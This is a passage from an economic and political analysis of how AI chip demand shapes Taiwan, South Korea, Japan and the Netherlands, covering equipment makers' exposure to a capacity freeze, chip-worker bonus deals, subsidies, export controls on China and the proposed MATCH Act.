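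Japan's figure is somewhat higher if it includes chips and other electronic components, of which Japan exported about ¥6 trillion in 2024. Together with chipmaking equipment, these made up about 10% of Japan's exports. That overstates the share driven by AI, because the components include many parts for cars and appliances as well as flash memory from the Japanese company Kioxia. Including chipmaking materials would raise the figure further, but a Japanese finance minister would probably still worry more about a fall in car sales than a fall in orders for chip machines.

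Tokyo Electron's sales to China rose and then began to level off, much as ASML's did.

| Year to March | Total sales (trillion yen) | China's share | Sales to China (trillion yen) | Sales elsewhere (trillion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.21 | about 24% | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 2024 | 1.83 | about 44% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2025 | 2.43 | about 41% | 1.0 | 1.4 |

China's share of Tokyo Electron's revenue reached 50% between April and June 2024, and was between about a third and two fifths during 2025. The company's sales outside China are only a loose guide to AI demand, because they include equipment for phone and car chips. They recovered by about 40% in the year to March 2025, when memory makers were investing heavily in HBM. At that point Tokyo Electron still relied on China for much more of its revenue than ASML does in 2026, so it would have lost a larger part of its business to an export control.

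### Why equipment orders can collapse while chip output holds steady

Chipmakers buy machines mainly to add capacity or replace old equipment. Suppose the world's factories have 100 units of capacity, and each year they add 20 units and replace 5. Equipment makers then receive orders for 25 units of capacity a year.

| | New capacity | Replacement | Equipment orders | Change in orders | Capacity a year later |
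|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom continues | 20 | 5 | 25 | | 120 |
| Growth halves | 10 | 5 | 15 | −40% | 110 |
| Capacity freezes | 0 | 5 | 5 | −80% | 100 |

Chip output doesn't fall in any of these cases. Under the freeze, TSMC's factories stay full, but ASML's orders fall to a fifth and stay low until the freeze ends. Even the middle case, in which the chip industry keeps growing by 10% a year, would be a severe recession for equipment makers.

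How far equipment orders fall in a freeze depends on how fast capacity was growing beforehand. If capacity grows by *g* percent a year and chipmakers replace *r* percent of it, a freeze removes a fraction *g*/(*g* + *r*) of orders. With replacement at 5%, a freeze removes half of orders if capacity was growing by 5%, and four fifths if it was growing by 20%. The AI boom therefore makes equipment makers richer but also more vulnerable to a freeze.

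The example leaves out a third reason to buy machines, which is to make better chips in the same factory. ASML reports that memory makers are replacing several passes through a DUV machine with a single EUV exposure, and that newer generations of memory need more lithography for each wafer. Some of that demand would continue under a limit on the number of wafers, but probably not if the rule also stopped chipmakers from moving to more advanced designs.

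The 2009 slump followed the same pattern as the example. Chip sales fell by about 9% worldwide, and sales of chipmaking equipment fell by 46%. ASML's machine sales fell by 53%, from €2.5 billion to €1.2 billion. Chipmakers had spare capacity during the financial crisis, so they had little reason to add more and could delay replacing their existing machines.

The same mechanism was at work in most of the world during the 2023 slump, but China's purchases hid it. Chip sales fell by about 8%, yet equipment sales fell by only 1%, because Chinese chipmakers bought 29% more equipment than the year before. Tokyo Electron's total sales fell by 17% in the year to March 2024, but its sales outside China fell by roughly 40%. A general limit on compute that included China would remove that offsetting demand.

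Orders also change before sales do. In the third quarter of 2024, ASML sold €7.5 billion worth of machines and services but received only €2.6 billion of new orders (ASML 2024). A year later, new orders had more than doubled to €5.4 billion, while sales were again €7.5 billion. ASML's backlog kept its sales steady. After a freeze, the company could keep delivering machines for a while if customers still wanted them, so the full loss of revenue might take a year or more to appear.

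Service revenue ought to be steadier, because it depends on machines that chipmakers already own. It was steadier in 2009, when ASML's revenue from service and upgrades fell by only 4%. Service and upgrades have since become much more important to ASML, bringing in €3.29 billion, or 28% of its sales, in the third quarter of 2026.

If machine sales fell by 80% and service revenue held up, ASML's total sales would fall by about 58%. But some service revenue also depends on growth. It rose by 54% in three quarters, from the €2.13 billion that ASML (2026) reported for the end of 2025, and the number of installed machines cannot have grown nearly that fast. Much of the increase came from upgrades that let customers produce more wafers with their existing machines. If half of the service revenue came from such upgrades and disappeared in a freeze, total sales would fall by about 72% instead of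 58%. A rule that limited the number of machines rather than chips could instead increase upgrade revenue, since upgrades would be the only legal way to produce more chips.

Japan's materials makers are safer than its equipment makers because chip factories use up wafers and light-sensitive film with every batch. Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo would keep selling to a factory that had stopped growing. Kioxia might gain from a freeze on chipmaking capacity while demand for flash memory kept rising, because its competitors could not expand either and prices would go up. But lower data center spending would hurt Kioxia, as it would Samsung and SK hynix.

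## Who inside these economies gains from AI chip sales, and who loses?

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with large stakes organize more easily than large groups with small ones. A rule change that helps a group benefits even the members who did nothing to bring it about, so each member has a reason to leave the campaigning to others. A member has reason to pay for the whole campaign alone only if their share of the group's benefit is greater than the campaign's cost.

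Suppose a $10 million campaign could stop a limit on AI compute that would cost South Korea's chipmakers $50 billion. If SK hynix bore half of that loss, it would lose 2,500 times what the campaign costs. Suppose the same limit would also make memory cheaper and save each of the country's roughly 22 million households $50 on a laptop. Together they would gain $1.1 billion, but no household would spend $10 million to save $50. Olson's argument therefore implies that chipmakers will lobby against limits while memory buyers stay quiet. He allowed one exception, for large groups that offer members something outsiders don't get, as some unions do with insurance or help with grievances.

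The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave a different reason to expect governments to protect industries in *Politics and Markets* (1977). Companies decide how much to invest and how many people to hire, and voters blame the government when companies do too little of either. Ministers therefore look after large employers and taxpayers even if nobody lobbies them. If Lindblom is right, Taiwan's government would protect its chipmakers more readily than the Dutch government would protect ASML, because Taiwan's economy depends on them much more. If Olson is right, ASML would lobby hard anyway. Lindblom's argument is harder to test because an industry that rarely lobbies may be weak or may already have what it wants.

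### Profits, pensions and city budgets

Samsung made an operating profit of 89.5 trillion won in the second quarter of 2026 and SK hynix made 60.5 trillion, according to *삼성·SK·마이크론, AI 호황에 커진 '성과급 셈법'* (권 and 황, 2026). Samsung has already sold all the HBM it will make in 2027. SK hynix has customers for its production through 2029, some with firm contracts and some still negotiating, according to *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026). Smaller suppliers have gained less so far, though *South Korea’s AI export boom begins to spread beyond semiconductor makers* (Korea Pro, 2026) points to growing demand for equipment, steel and machinery.

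Many people who have never bought a share own part of these companies through the state. South Korea's National Pension Service held around 7% of both Samsung and SK hynix in 2025, and a Taiwanese government fund holds about 6% of TSMC. But foreign investors own about half of Samsung and most of TSMC. They can't vote in Korean or Taiwanese elections, so they can influence policy only through the companies or by selling their shares.

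Share prices can also fall long before chip sales do. SK hynix closed at 2.919 million won on June 22, 2026 and at 1.5 million on August 19, though nobody had imposed a limit on compute. Investors were worried that AI data center construction was near its peak. If governments were seriously negotiating a cap, share prices could plausibly fall in a similar way years before it took effect, which would give shareholders reason to fight it as soon as it was proposed.

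National treasuries gain through corporate tax, which makes up much of the Korean government's share of the chip windfall. Korean cities also tax company profits, so the mayors of chip towns in Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, have a direct interest in memory prices. Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won in 2023, and the next year cities such as Suwon and Icheon collected little or nothing from companies that had been their largest taxpayers.

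In Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters, and in Eindhoven, high salaries support local shops and push up house prices. Homeowners gain from the boom, while tenants and first-time buyers who work in other industries may well lose.

### Bonuses worth half a million dollars

In 2025 SK hynix agreed with its unions to put 10% of operating profit into an uncapped bonus pool every year for ten years. The company then did far better than expected. *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (Nam, 2026) puts expected operating profit for 2026 at 250 trillion won, which would create a pool of 25 trillion won, or about 700 million won ($512,000) for each of roughly 35,000 employees.

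Management responded by proposing to pay up to 70% of the bonus in company shares. The unions objected that their members' pay would rise and fall with the share price. In August the production workers voted down, by 25 votes, a deal that paid 60% of the bonus in shares. In September 57% of them accepted an even split between shares and cash, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*. The agreement also lets the company defer up to 3% of wages when it makes a loss. Some employees had already founded a new union to demand the whole bonus in cash. Some shareholders sued the chief executive, arguing that bonuses tied to profit need shareholder approval.

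Samsung's union asked for 15% of operating profit for chip workers and planned an 18-day strike by nearly 48,000 members (RTÉ, *Samsung union suspends planned strike after reaching tentative pay deal*, 2026). They settled in May 2026, a day before the strike was due to begin. Samsung kept its existing bonus, capped at half of an employee's annual salary, and added a new one worth 10.5% of the chip division's operating profit. About 78,000 employees could each receive roughly $370,000 for 2026 (Sobhan, *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*, 2026).

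| | SK hynix | Samsung's chip division |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus pool | 10% of operating profit | 10.5% of the division's operating profit |
| Employees covered | About 35,000 | About 78,000 |
| Average bonus for 2026 | About $512,000 | About $370,000 |
| Form of payment | Half cash, half shares | Shares, a third of which employees can sell at once |
| Last year of the scheme | 2034 | 2035 |

Samsung's new bonus would be paid only if the chip division earns at least 200 trillion won a year from 2026 to 2028, and 100 trillion won a year from 2029 to 2035, according to Digital Today's *Samsung Electronics management and union reach tentative wage deal, halt general strike*. In the first three years, the bonus pool would be 21 trillion won, or about 270 million won per person on average, if the division earned exactly 200 trillion won, and zero if it earned slightly less.

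The division earned 89.2 trillion won in the second quarter of 2026, or about 357 trillion won at an annual rate. Profit would have to fall about 44% from that rate to drop below the threshold. The Bank of Korea's combined shock, in which memory prices in 2028 are 51% below its main forecast, could easily cause such a fall. A compute cap that lowered prices by a similar amount would cost an SK hynix employee a large part of the bonus but might cost a Samsung employee all of it.

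Chip workers at the two companies therefore have more at stake than most voters and can act through their unions. But the two bonus schemes cover only about 113,000 people, or roughly 0.4% of South Korea's workers. Their jobs may also be fairly safe. Bumki Son of Barclays described the deals as almost a free option, because Korean law protects employees in a downturn and they now share the profits of a boom.

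### What the unions have asked for

None of the unions in these disputes included support for or opposition to a limit on AI compute in its demands. The disputes were about pay, and at Samsung they were mostly between unions, because the new bonus goes only to the chip division. The deal won 80.6% of the vote in a union centered on chip staff but 21.1% in one with more members in phones, televisions and appliances, according to Digital Today's *Samsung Electronics wage deal approved with 73.7 percent support, easing strike fears*. About 18,000 members then left the largest union, which lost its majority among Samsung employees, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026).

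Demands for a share of profits have spread beyond South Korea's memory makers. The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026) reports that Hyundai Motor's assembly workers went on partial strike in July to demand up to 30% of profit. In Taiwan, the union at the American memory maker Micron rejected one-off bonuses of up to NT$1 million and asked for 15% of the company's worldwide operating profit.

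The closest thing to a union position on limiting AI comes from outside the chip industry. Hyundai's union has said that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement", and it wants job guarantees before the company brings in humanoid robots. A leading European trade union organization is asking for legislation on AI at work. Both demands concern how employers use AI, and employers could meet them without anyone buying fewer chips.

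If a compute cap became a serious prospect, Korean unions would probably be divided over it. Samsung's chip workers would have strong reason to oppose it. Hyundai's workers, who belong to a larger and more experienced union movement, might see some benefit in a rule that slowed the development of robots.

The government's behavior in the Samsung dispute fits Lindblom's argument well. Its interest seems to be in keeping the factories running, regardless of who gets the bonuses. A long strike would have cut exports and tax revenue, so the government had its own reasons to prevent one. A cabinet minister took part directly in the negotiations, which JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026) calls highly unusual for talks at a single company. But the government has not simply taken the workers' side. According to 권 (2026), in a report on a parliamentary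 hearing with the union's leader, the labor ministry later issued guidance that bonuses set as a share of profit cannot be grounds for a labor dispute.

### Chipmakers as investors in AI developers

Some producers have invested in companies that train AI systems. In September 2025, ASML announced a €1.3 billion investment in Mistral, a French AI developer (ASML, 2025). The investment gave ASML about 11% of the company and a seat on its strategic committee, which has an advisory role (RTTNews, *ASML partners with Mistral AI to boost innovation*). A year later, Samsung led Mistral's next funding round, which raised €3 billion and valued the company at more than €21 billion (Stanciuc, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, 2026). ASML took part again (Nieuws.nl, *Mistral AI nu 21 miljard waard na 3 mrd investering*, 2026) and has also agreed to buy computing capacity that Mistral has yet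 to build.

These are small investments for such profitable companies. If ASML had bought nothing in the second round, it would still own roughly 9% of Mistral, worth about €2 billion. ASML made more than twice that in profit in the third quarter of 2026. The company seems unlikely to change its position on a compute cap to protect the stake, when a freeze on chipmaking capacity would cost it far more in lost orders.

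The stake could matter more for a ceiling on training runs, which might restrict what Mistral can develop but leave equipment sales largely intact. Even then the effect is uncertain, because Mistral trains smaller models than the American leaders, and a ceiling high enough to limit only the leaders might help it catch up.

South Korean companies have closer commercial ties to AI developers. In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK that projected demand for 900,000 wafers of DRAM a month, about 40% of world capacity by some estimates at the time. Jie describes the figure as a production target, not a binding order. SK Telecom, a sister company of SK hynix, invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023. SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, says Anthropic has asked SK hynix to help supply chips for its own accelerators (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic seeks SK Hynix supply for AI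 chips, SK chair says*).

The largest announcements came during President Lee Jae Myung's visit to San Francisco in July 2026, when Korean companies agreed to pursue partnerships worth $950 billion with American technology companies, according to Nam (2026), in *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms*. Lee was present when Samsung signed a $200 billion memorandum with the chip designer Broadcom for supplies through 2030, and SK signed a letter of intent with Nvidia worth more than $500 billion. Such documents usually don't oblige anyone to buy anything, so most of the $950 billion could go unspent without a breach of contract.

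Still, Lee has tied his reputation to these sales. He used the trip to present South Korea as a place where the world would test and produce AI. Having promoted the partnerships in person, he would find it awkward to sign a treaty that canceled them a few years later.

### ASML and the European Union's AI Act

Besides its better-known disputes over sales to China, ASML has lobbied on AI regulation. In July 2025 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, and the heads of more than 40 other European companies asked the European Commission for a "two-year clock-stop" on parts of the AI Act (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). They wanted to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, due in August 2026, and those for general-purpose models, due in August 2025.

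The Act's rules for general-purpose models come closest to limiting compute. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, and the developer must then meet extra duties to test the model and report serious incidents. The signatories were asking to delay one of the few laws anywhere that treats computing power as a sign of danger, but they were not opposing a compute cap, because the Act doesn't set one.

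The general-purpose rules took effect on time anyway. In November 2025 the Commission did propose delaying the high-risk rules, but American technology companies and several European governments had also asked for relief, and there is no good way to separate ASML's influence from theirs.

ASML might have signed the letter for the same reason as Siemens and Philips, which use AI in their products and would have to comply with the Act. Its interest in Mistral, whose chief executive also signed, seems a less likely explanation, because ASML announced its investment two months after the letter. In May 2026 Fouquet joined the heads of Mistral, Airbus, Siemens and three other companies in a newspaper article that urged Europe not to "regulate ahead of innovation", which ASML (2026) republished. The article calls for simpler digital rules, easier mergers and more capital, but does not mention limits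 on chips or computing power.

Olson would expect roughly this, since a single company with a great deal at stake is willing to spend its chief executive's time on the matter. It is weaker evidence of how ASML would react to a compute cap, because a company can dislike the AI Act's paperwork and have no view on whether anyone should train a superintelligence. But ASML has the contacts and allies to campaign against a cap if it decides to.

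### Public money for chips

All four governments have committed public money to chips, in quite different ways.

| | Main commitments by the end of 2025 | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | NT$300 billion over ten years for chip-based innovation | Tax credits of 25% on research and 5% on advanced equipment |
| South Korea | A 33 trillion won chip package, much of it loans, and access to a 150 trillion won fund for strategic industries | Tax credit of 20% on large chipmakers' investment |
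| Japan | More than ¥10 trillion for chips and AI by fiscal 2030 | Up to ¥1.2 trillion, largely from earlier budgets, for TSMC's two plants in Kumamoto |
| Netherlands | €2.5 billion for the Eindhoven region | Spending goes to housing, transport, the power grid and technical training |

These totals are hard to compare, because a loan costs a government much less than a grant of the same size and the Korean fund includes private money. They also don't closely match how much each economy depends on AI demand. Relative to GDP, Japan has promised about eight times as much as the Netherlands, though neither economy relies much on that demand. Japan is trying to rebuild an industry it largely lost in the 1990s, partly for national security.

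Subsidies are therefore weak evidence that a government is protecting today's sales, but they do give officials a reason to resist limits on compute. A Japanese minister who has spent public money on a new factory will not want to explain why an international agreement keeps it running at half capacity.

The Dutch government's €2.5 billion package shows how lobbying and dependence can work together. In early 2024 ASML's then chief executive, Peter Wennink, publicly criticized plans to restrict migration and signalled that the company might expand abroad. The government put the package together within weeks. Olson would predict ASML's lobbying, but it worked for the reason Lindblom gives, which is that ministers feared losing the investment. A threat to move would be much less effective against a general limit on compute that applied in every country where ASML might go.

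### Who pays for the boom?

Memory buyers have the clearest grievance. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of working memory needs eight standard 16-gigabit chips. At November's contract price of $51 each, those chips cost $408, or $48 more than in July. Makers of phones and games consoles also face higher memory prices. Several of the affected manufacturers are large companies in these economies, including Sony and Nintendo in Japan and Asus and Acer in Taiwan.

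Samsung both gains and loses from AI chip sales. Its chip division earned 89.2 trillion of the group's 89.5 trillion won in operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, leaving about 0.3 trillion won for everything else. A year earlier, the division that makes phones, televisions and appliances alone earned 3.3 trillion won. Expensive memory is probably only one reason for the fall, but it means the chip division's profits come partly at the expense of the device division.

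Workers in the device division received a settlement of 6 million won (about $4,400), while their colleagues in memory expected hundreds of millions of won. At the parliamentary hearing, the opposition lawmaker Woo Jae-jun suggested that profits from phones and appliances had paid for investment in chips during the losses of 2023. The device workers protested in July, and one of their unions planned further rallies near the chairman's home in September. They want a larger bonus and have not demanded cheaper memory.

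Other electronics makers have little reason to campaign for limits on AI. Their competitors pay more for memory too, so each can raise prices without losing many customers to the others. They also need Samsung and SK hynix to keep supplying them during a shortage, and a phone company that called for a cap on AI chips could be supplied after its competitors.

It is less clear that other exporters have lost because of AI. South Korea's car exports were $6.23 billion in November 2026, 2.8% lower than a year earlier, but exports of 17 of the country's 20 main products grew, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026). If the chip boom were crowding out other Korean industries, one would expect more than three products to have stagnated or declined. American tariffs and Hyundai's growing production in the United States are more obvious explanations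 for the fall in car exports. An export boom can harm other industries through Dutch disease, named after the effect of natural gas on Dutch manufacturing. Foreign buyers bid up the currency, which makes the country's other goods more expensive abroad. One month of weak car exports doesn't show that this is happening in South Korea.

In Taiwan the gap between industries is wider. The Taiwan Institute of Economic Research found that AI demand supports makers of chips, advanced packaging and servers, while industries outside AI still face weak demand, according to EconoTimes' *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand* (2026). AI may have harmed these other industries by competing with them for engineers and electricity, or it may just not have helped them. In the second case, a cap on compute wouldn't help a struggling machine-tool maker, and it would reduce the tax revenue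 that might pay for government aid.

Households lose through higher prices for electronics and, in some places, for housing. Electricity is also a source of conflict. TSMC uses nearly a tenth of Taiwan's power, and Taiwan closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. In a referendum three months later, about three quarters of voters supported restarting the plant, but too few people voted for the result to count. No comparable campaign has asked TSMC to use less power.

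Residents have organized most effectively against particular buildings and power lines. In 2024 the Korean city of Hanam refused a permit for a substation meant to help bring power to the Seoul region, but the state utility won an appeal. In the Netherlands, local opposition to a Meta data center in Zeewolde contributed to a nine-month national halt on new hyperscale sites in 2022, and the government later restricted them to a few locations. Meta abandoned the project. Dutch residents and politicians limited data centers without a fight with ASML, whose customers make the chips and which loses nothing when a data center is built in another country instead.

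## How have these economies responded to export controls on China?

Between 2022 and 2025, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan went along with American export controls on China, usually after bargaining over the details. The controls cost them fairly little, partly because Chinese companies bought more of the products that remained legal. In 2026 the Dutch government has openly campaigned against the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would cut off much more of ASML's Chinese business whether or not the Netherlands agreed. Strong AI demand helps explain why chipmakers accepted the earlier controls, but little of the Dutch resistance.

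### The American rules of October 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses for sales of the most powerful accelerators to China, which it would refuse by default. It also restricted sales of American tools to Chinese factories that made advanced processors or memory, and barred Americans from helping those factories. Foreign companies had to comply too, because the foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC uses American tools in all its advanced factories, so it could no longer make restricted chips for Chinese customers.

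In 2020 the United States had already used the same rule to stop TSMC from supplying the Chinese company Huawei, which had provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue the year before. TSMC sold the capacity to other customers, and its revenue in dollars grew by about 25% in 2021, its first full year without Huawei. When the United States issued the broader rules in 2022, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, called their effect limited and manageable. Taiwan's economics ministry said that Taiwanese chipmakers would obey the law.

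ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China until it had worked out what the US export controls allowed. It expected little direct loss, because it builds its machines in Europe and most of them contained too little American technology for the controls to cover.

### Samsung's and SK hynix's plants in China

South Korea had more to lose because its companies make much of their memory in China. Samsung's factory in Xi'an produced around 40% of its flash memory, and SK hynix's factory in Wuxi produced a similar share of its DRAM. SK hynix was also taking over a flash memory plant in Dalian from Intel. A memory factory that can't import new tools soon falls behind its competitors on cost. That October, an SK hynix executive told investors that in an extreme case the company might sell its Chinese plant or move the equipment to South Korea.

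The South Korean government asked for an exemption for its companies' chip plants in China and did not challenge the rules. The US government first gave the plants one year's permission to import American tools. In October 2023 it made the permission indefinite by naming them "validated end users", so suppliers no longer needed a license for each shipment.

The Trump administration announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw this status at the end of the year. It said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade. South Korea's trade ministry kept negotiating, and in December the United States approved shipments for 2026. TSMC received a similar annual approval for its plant in Nanjing, which makes older chips. Annual approvals keep the plants open, but few companies would invest heavily in a plant that might lose its supply of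 tools the following year.

South Korea was less accommodating over Micron. In May 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from Micron, an American company. American officials and lawmakers did not want Samsung and SK hynix to take over the lost sales, but South Korea's vice trade minister said the companies would decide for themselves.

### The Dutch and Japanese licensing rules of 2023

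The American rules still allowed Chinese factories to buy many kinds of machine from ASML, Tokyo Electron or the Japanese lithography company Nikon, so Washington asked the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict those sales. Officials from the three countries reached an agreement in January 2023 but didn't publish it.

Japan announced its rules in March 2023 and put them into effect in July. Exporters of 23 types of chipmaking equipment now need a license for each sale, except to 42 countries and regions that Japan treats as low-risk. The rules don't name China, and the trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, denied that Japan was targeting any particular country. He expected little effect on Japanese companies.

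The Netherlands followed in September by requiring export licenses for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. The Dutch government had kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China since 2019. ASML said the new rules would not materially change its financial outlook.

In October 2023 the US government went further and claimed control over sales of two older ASML immersion machines to advanced Chinese chip factories. Around the end of that year, the Dutch government withdrew part of a license it had already given ASML, reportedly at American request. In September 2024 it began requiring its own license for the two older machines. ASML called this a technical change because it would now ask the Dutch government, instead of the US government, for permission to sell the same machines.

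The Dutch and Japanese governments did not give up much by agreeing to export controls in 2023. China's share of sales at both ASML and Tokyo Electron rose sharply between 2023 and 2024. Chinese chipmakers hurried to buy machines before the rules took effect and bought many others that the rules never covered. The 2023 agreement is therefore poor evidence that either government would accept a large loss.

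### Controls on memory, foundry customers and rented chips

In November 2024, TSMC told Chinese AI chip designers that it would stop making their most advanced products. Researchers had found a processor made by TSMC inside a Huawei accelerator, and the Commerce Department had ordered TSMC to halt such shipments.

A month later the United States restricted sales of HBM to China, including HBM that Korean companies made with American technology. SK hynix lost almost nothing, because it was selling nearly all of its HBM to Nvidia and other customers outside China. Samsung had more to lose, because it was selling older versions to Chinese buyers and had not yet won Nvidia's approval for its newest HBM. South Korea's trade ministry expected the overall effect to be limited.

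The same package extended American control over foreign-made chip tools, but exempted tools from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. Tools from South Korea and Taiwan were not exempt. The exemption gave the Dutch and Japanese governments a practical reason to cooperate, because an ally that wrote its own rules could keep American officials from regulating its companies' tool exports.

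Taiwan has also imposed its own restrictions on China. It has long required official approval for chip investments there. In December 2023 it put chipmaking at 14 nanometers and below on a list of protected national technologies. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, to the list of organizations that Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply. American rules already stopped TSMC from making advanced chips for either company, so the permits probably matter more for Taiwanese firms that supply materials or build factories.

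Taiwan's government has its own reasons to support these controls, since China claims the island and Chinese foundries compete with Taiwanese ones. It may therefore gladly restrict exports to China and still oppose a limit on what TSMC sells to Americans.

The latest American rule applies to chips in data centers outside China, where Chinese AI developers had been renting Nvidia chips. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires no new law in Taiwan or South Korea. If a data center in Malaysia cancels an order because it can't get a license, other buyers will probably take the chips while supply is short.

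### What the MATCH Act would do

The Biden administration updated its chip controls every year from October 2022, but the Trump administration made no substantive change to the rules on chips and equipment for well over a year after December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Members of Congress who wanted tighter rules decided to write them into law. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on April 2, 2026, and a Senate version followed.

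The bill would have American officials list the chipmaking machines that China can't yet make in large numbers to a comparable standard, and the Chinese factories that most need restricting. They would then ask each ally that makes such machines not to sell them anywhere in China, and not to sell the listed factories any equipment or parts subject to American law.

If an ally did not adopt these controls in time, the United States would impose them itself. It could claim jurisdiction over machines with any amount of American content, or forbid the use of American parts in machines for China. ASML would struggle to avoid either measure, because its subsidiary in San Diego makes the light sources for its DUV machines.

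When the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill later in April, Baumgartner offered a softer text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| | Original bill | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to adopt matching controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Policy on license applications for covered machines | Refusal | Presumption of refusal |
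| Servicing at listed factories | Refusal | License required |
| Chinese chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC |

CXMT and YMTC are China's main makers of DRAM and flash memory. Huawei and Hua Hong could still be on the list under the substitute if they ran factories that made advanced chips.

Both texts cover immersion DUV machines regardless of how precisely they align one layer of a chip with the next. SMIC has used such machines, with repeated exposures, to make Huawei's AI processors without EUV. The Netherlands already requires a license for ASML's current immersion machines, but it decides case by case. Under the bill, it would have to presume that each application should be denied.

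The rules on servicing could matter as much as those on new sales. The bill's definition of servicing includes repairs, software updates, training and remote advice. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a ban would gradually disable machines that Chinese factories have already paid for. The substitute would require only a license, but it's unclear how often officials would grant one. In formal answers to the lower house in May, the Dutch government took the bill to mean that officials would normally refuse (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2026).

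Both texts exempt foreign companies' existing factories in China, so Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC could keep buying tools for their Chinese plants if they had the American permissions they already need. The law would expire after five years.

The MATCH Act's 150-day deadline would be tight. In 2023 the Netherlands took 177 days from announcing its licensing rules to applying them, and Japan took 114. Those rules were narrower, and both governments had already agreed to them. If the Act became law at the end of December 2026, the deadline would fall around the end of May 2027.

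### Its progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on April 22, and 19 Republicans and 9 Democrats have cosponsored it, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). In July its supporters arranged to attach it to the Senate's annual defense bill along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, according to Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips.

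House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three measures in the defense bill when Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan on December 3. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the MATCH Act will probably become law unless negotiators remove it. They removed a similar measure on chip sales in 2025, after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

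According to Faisal, the negotiated version returns to 150 days for allies but keeps the license requirement for servicing. The Dutch would therefore keep only one of the April substitute's two main concessions.

### The American case for the bill

Supporters point out that American toolmakers face restrictions that their foreign competitors don't. The Vandenberg Coalition's *STATEMENT*, an endorsement from a foreign-policy group, objects that companies in the Netherlands and Japan can sell and service tools that American ones cannot. If a Chinese factory can replace a forbidden American machine with a Japanese one, an American company loses a sale and China is no worse off. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by a lobbying group, calls this difference in restrictions the allied gap.

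The security argument is stronger than the fairness argument. Refusing to sell China accelerators achieves less if Chinese factories can make their own, and those factories still depend on imported lithography machines. The Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* describes the bill's target as equipment that adversaries cannot build themselves. American lawmakers had been worried about ASML's sales for some time. In November 2024 a Dutch member of parliament asked ministers about Congress's demand for details of the company's exports to China, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2024).

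Commercial interests also shaped the text. The substitute forbids any extension of the deadline that would harm the technological leadership of American companies relative to allied ones. It also provides that nothing in the act directs officials to adopt controls that allies don't match. A Dutch reader could reasonably conclude that Washington wants ASML to share a burden that Applied Materials and Lam Research, two large American toolmakers, already carry. This makes Dutch politicians less likely to believe the security argument, even if it is correct.

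### The Dutch campaign

The Dutch government began with private diplomacy. The prime minister and two other ministers raised the bill while accompanying the king and queen to the United States in the spring. By June, cabinet members had made two trips to Washington over it in a short period, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was visibly irritated after his talks, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

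In November, as the defense bill neared completion, Dutch ministers became more outspoken. The government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On November 26, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went much too far, and he warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

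That warning goes somewhat beyond the published texts. ASML could still sell older, non-immersion machines to Chinese factories outside the restricted list and supply the foreign-owned plants. But the list would include several of China's biggest chipmakers. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion a year in sales is at risk, nearly all the sales ASML expects in China in 2026.

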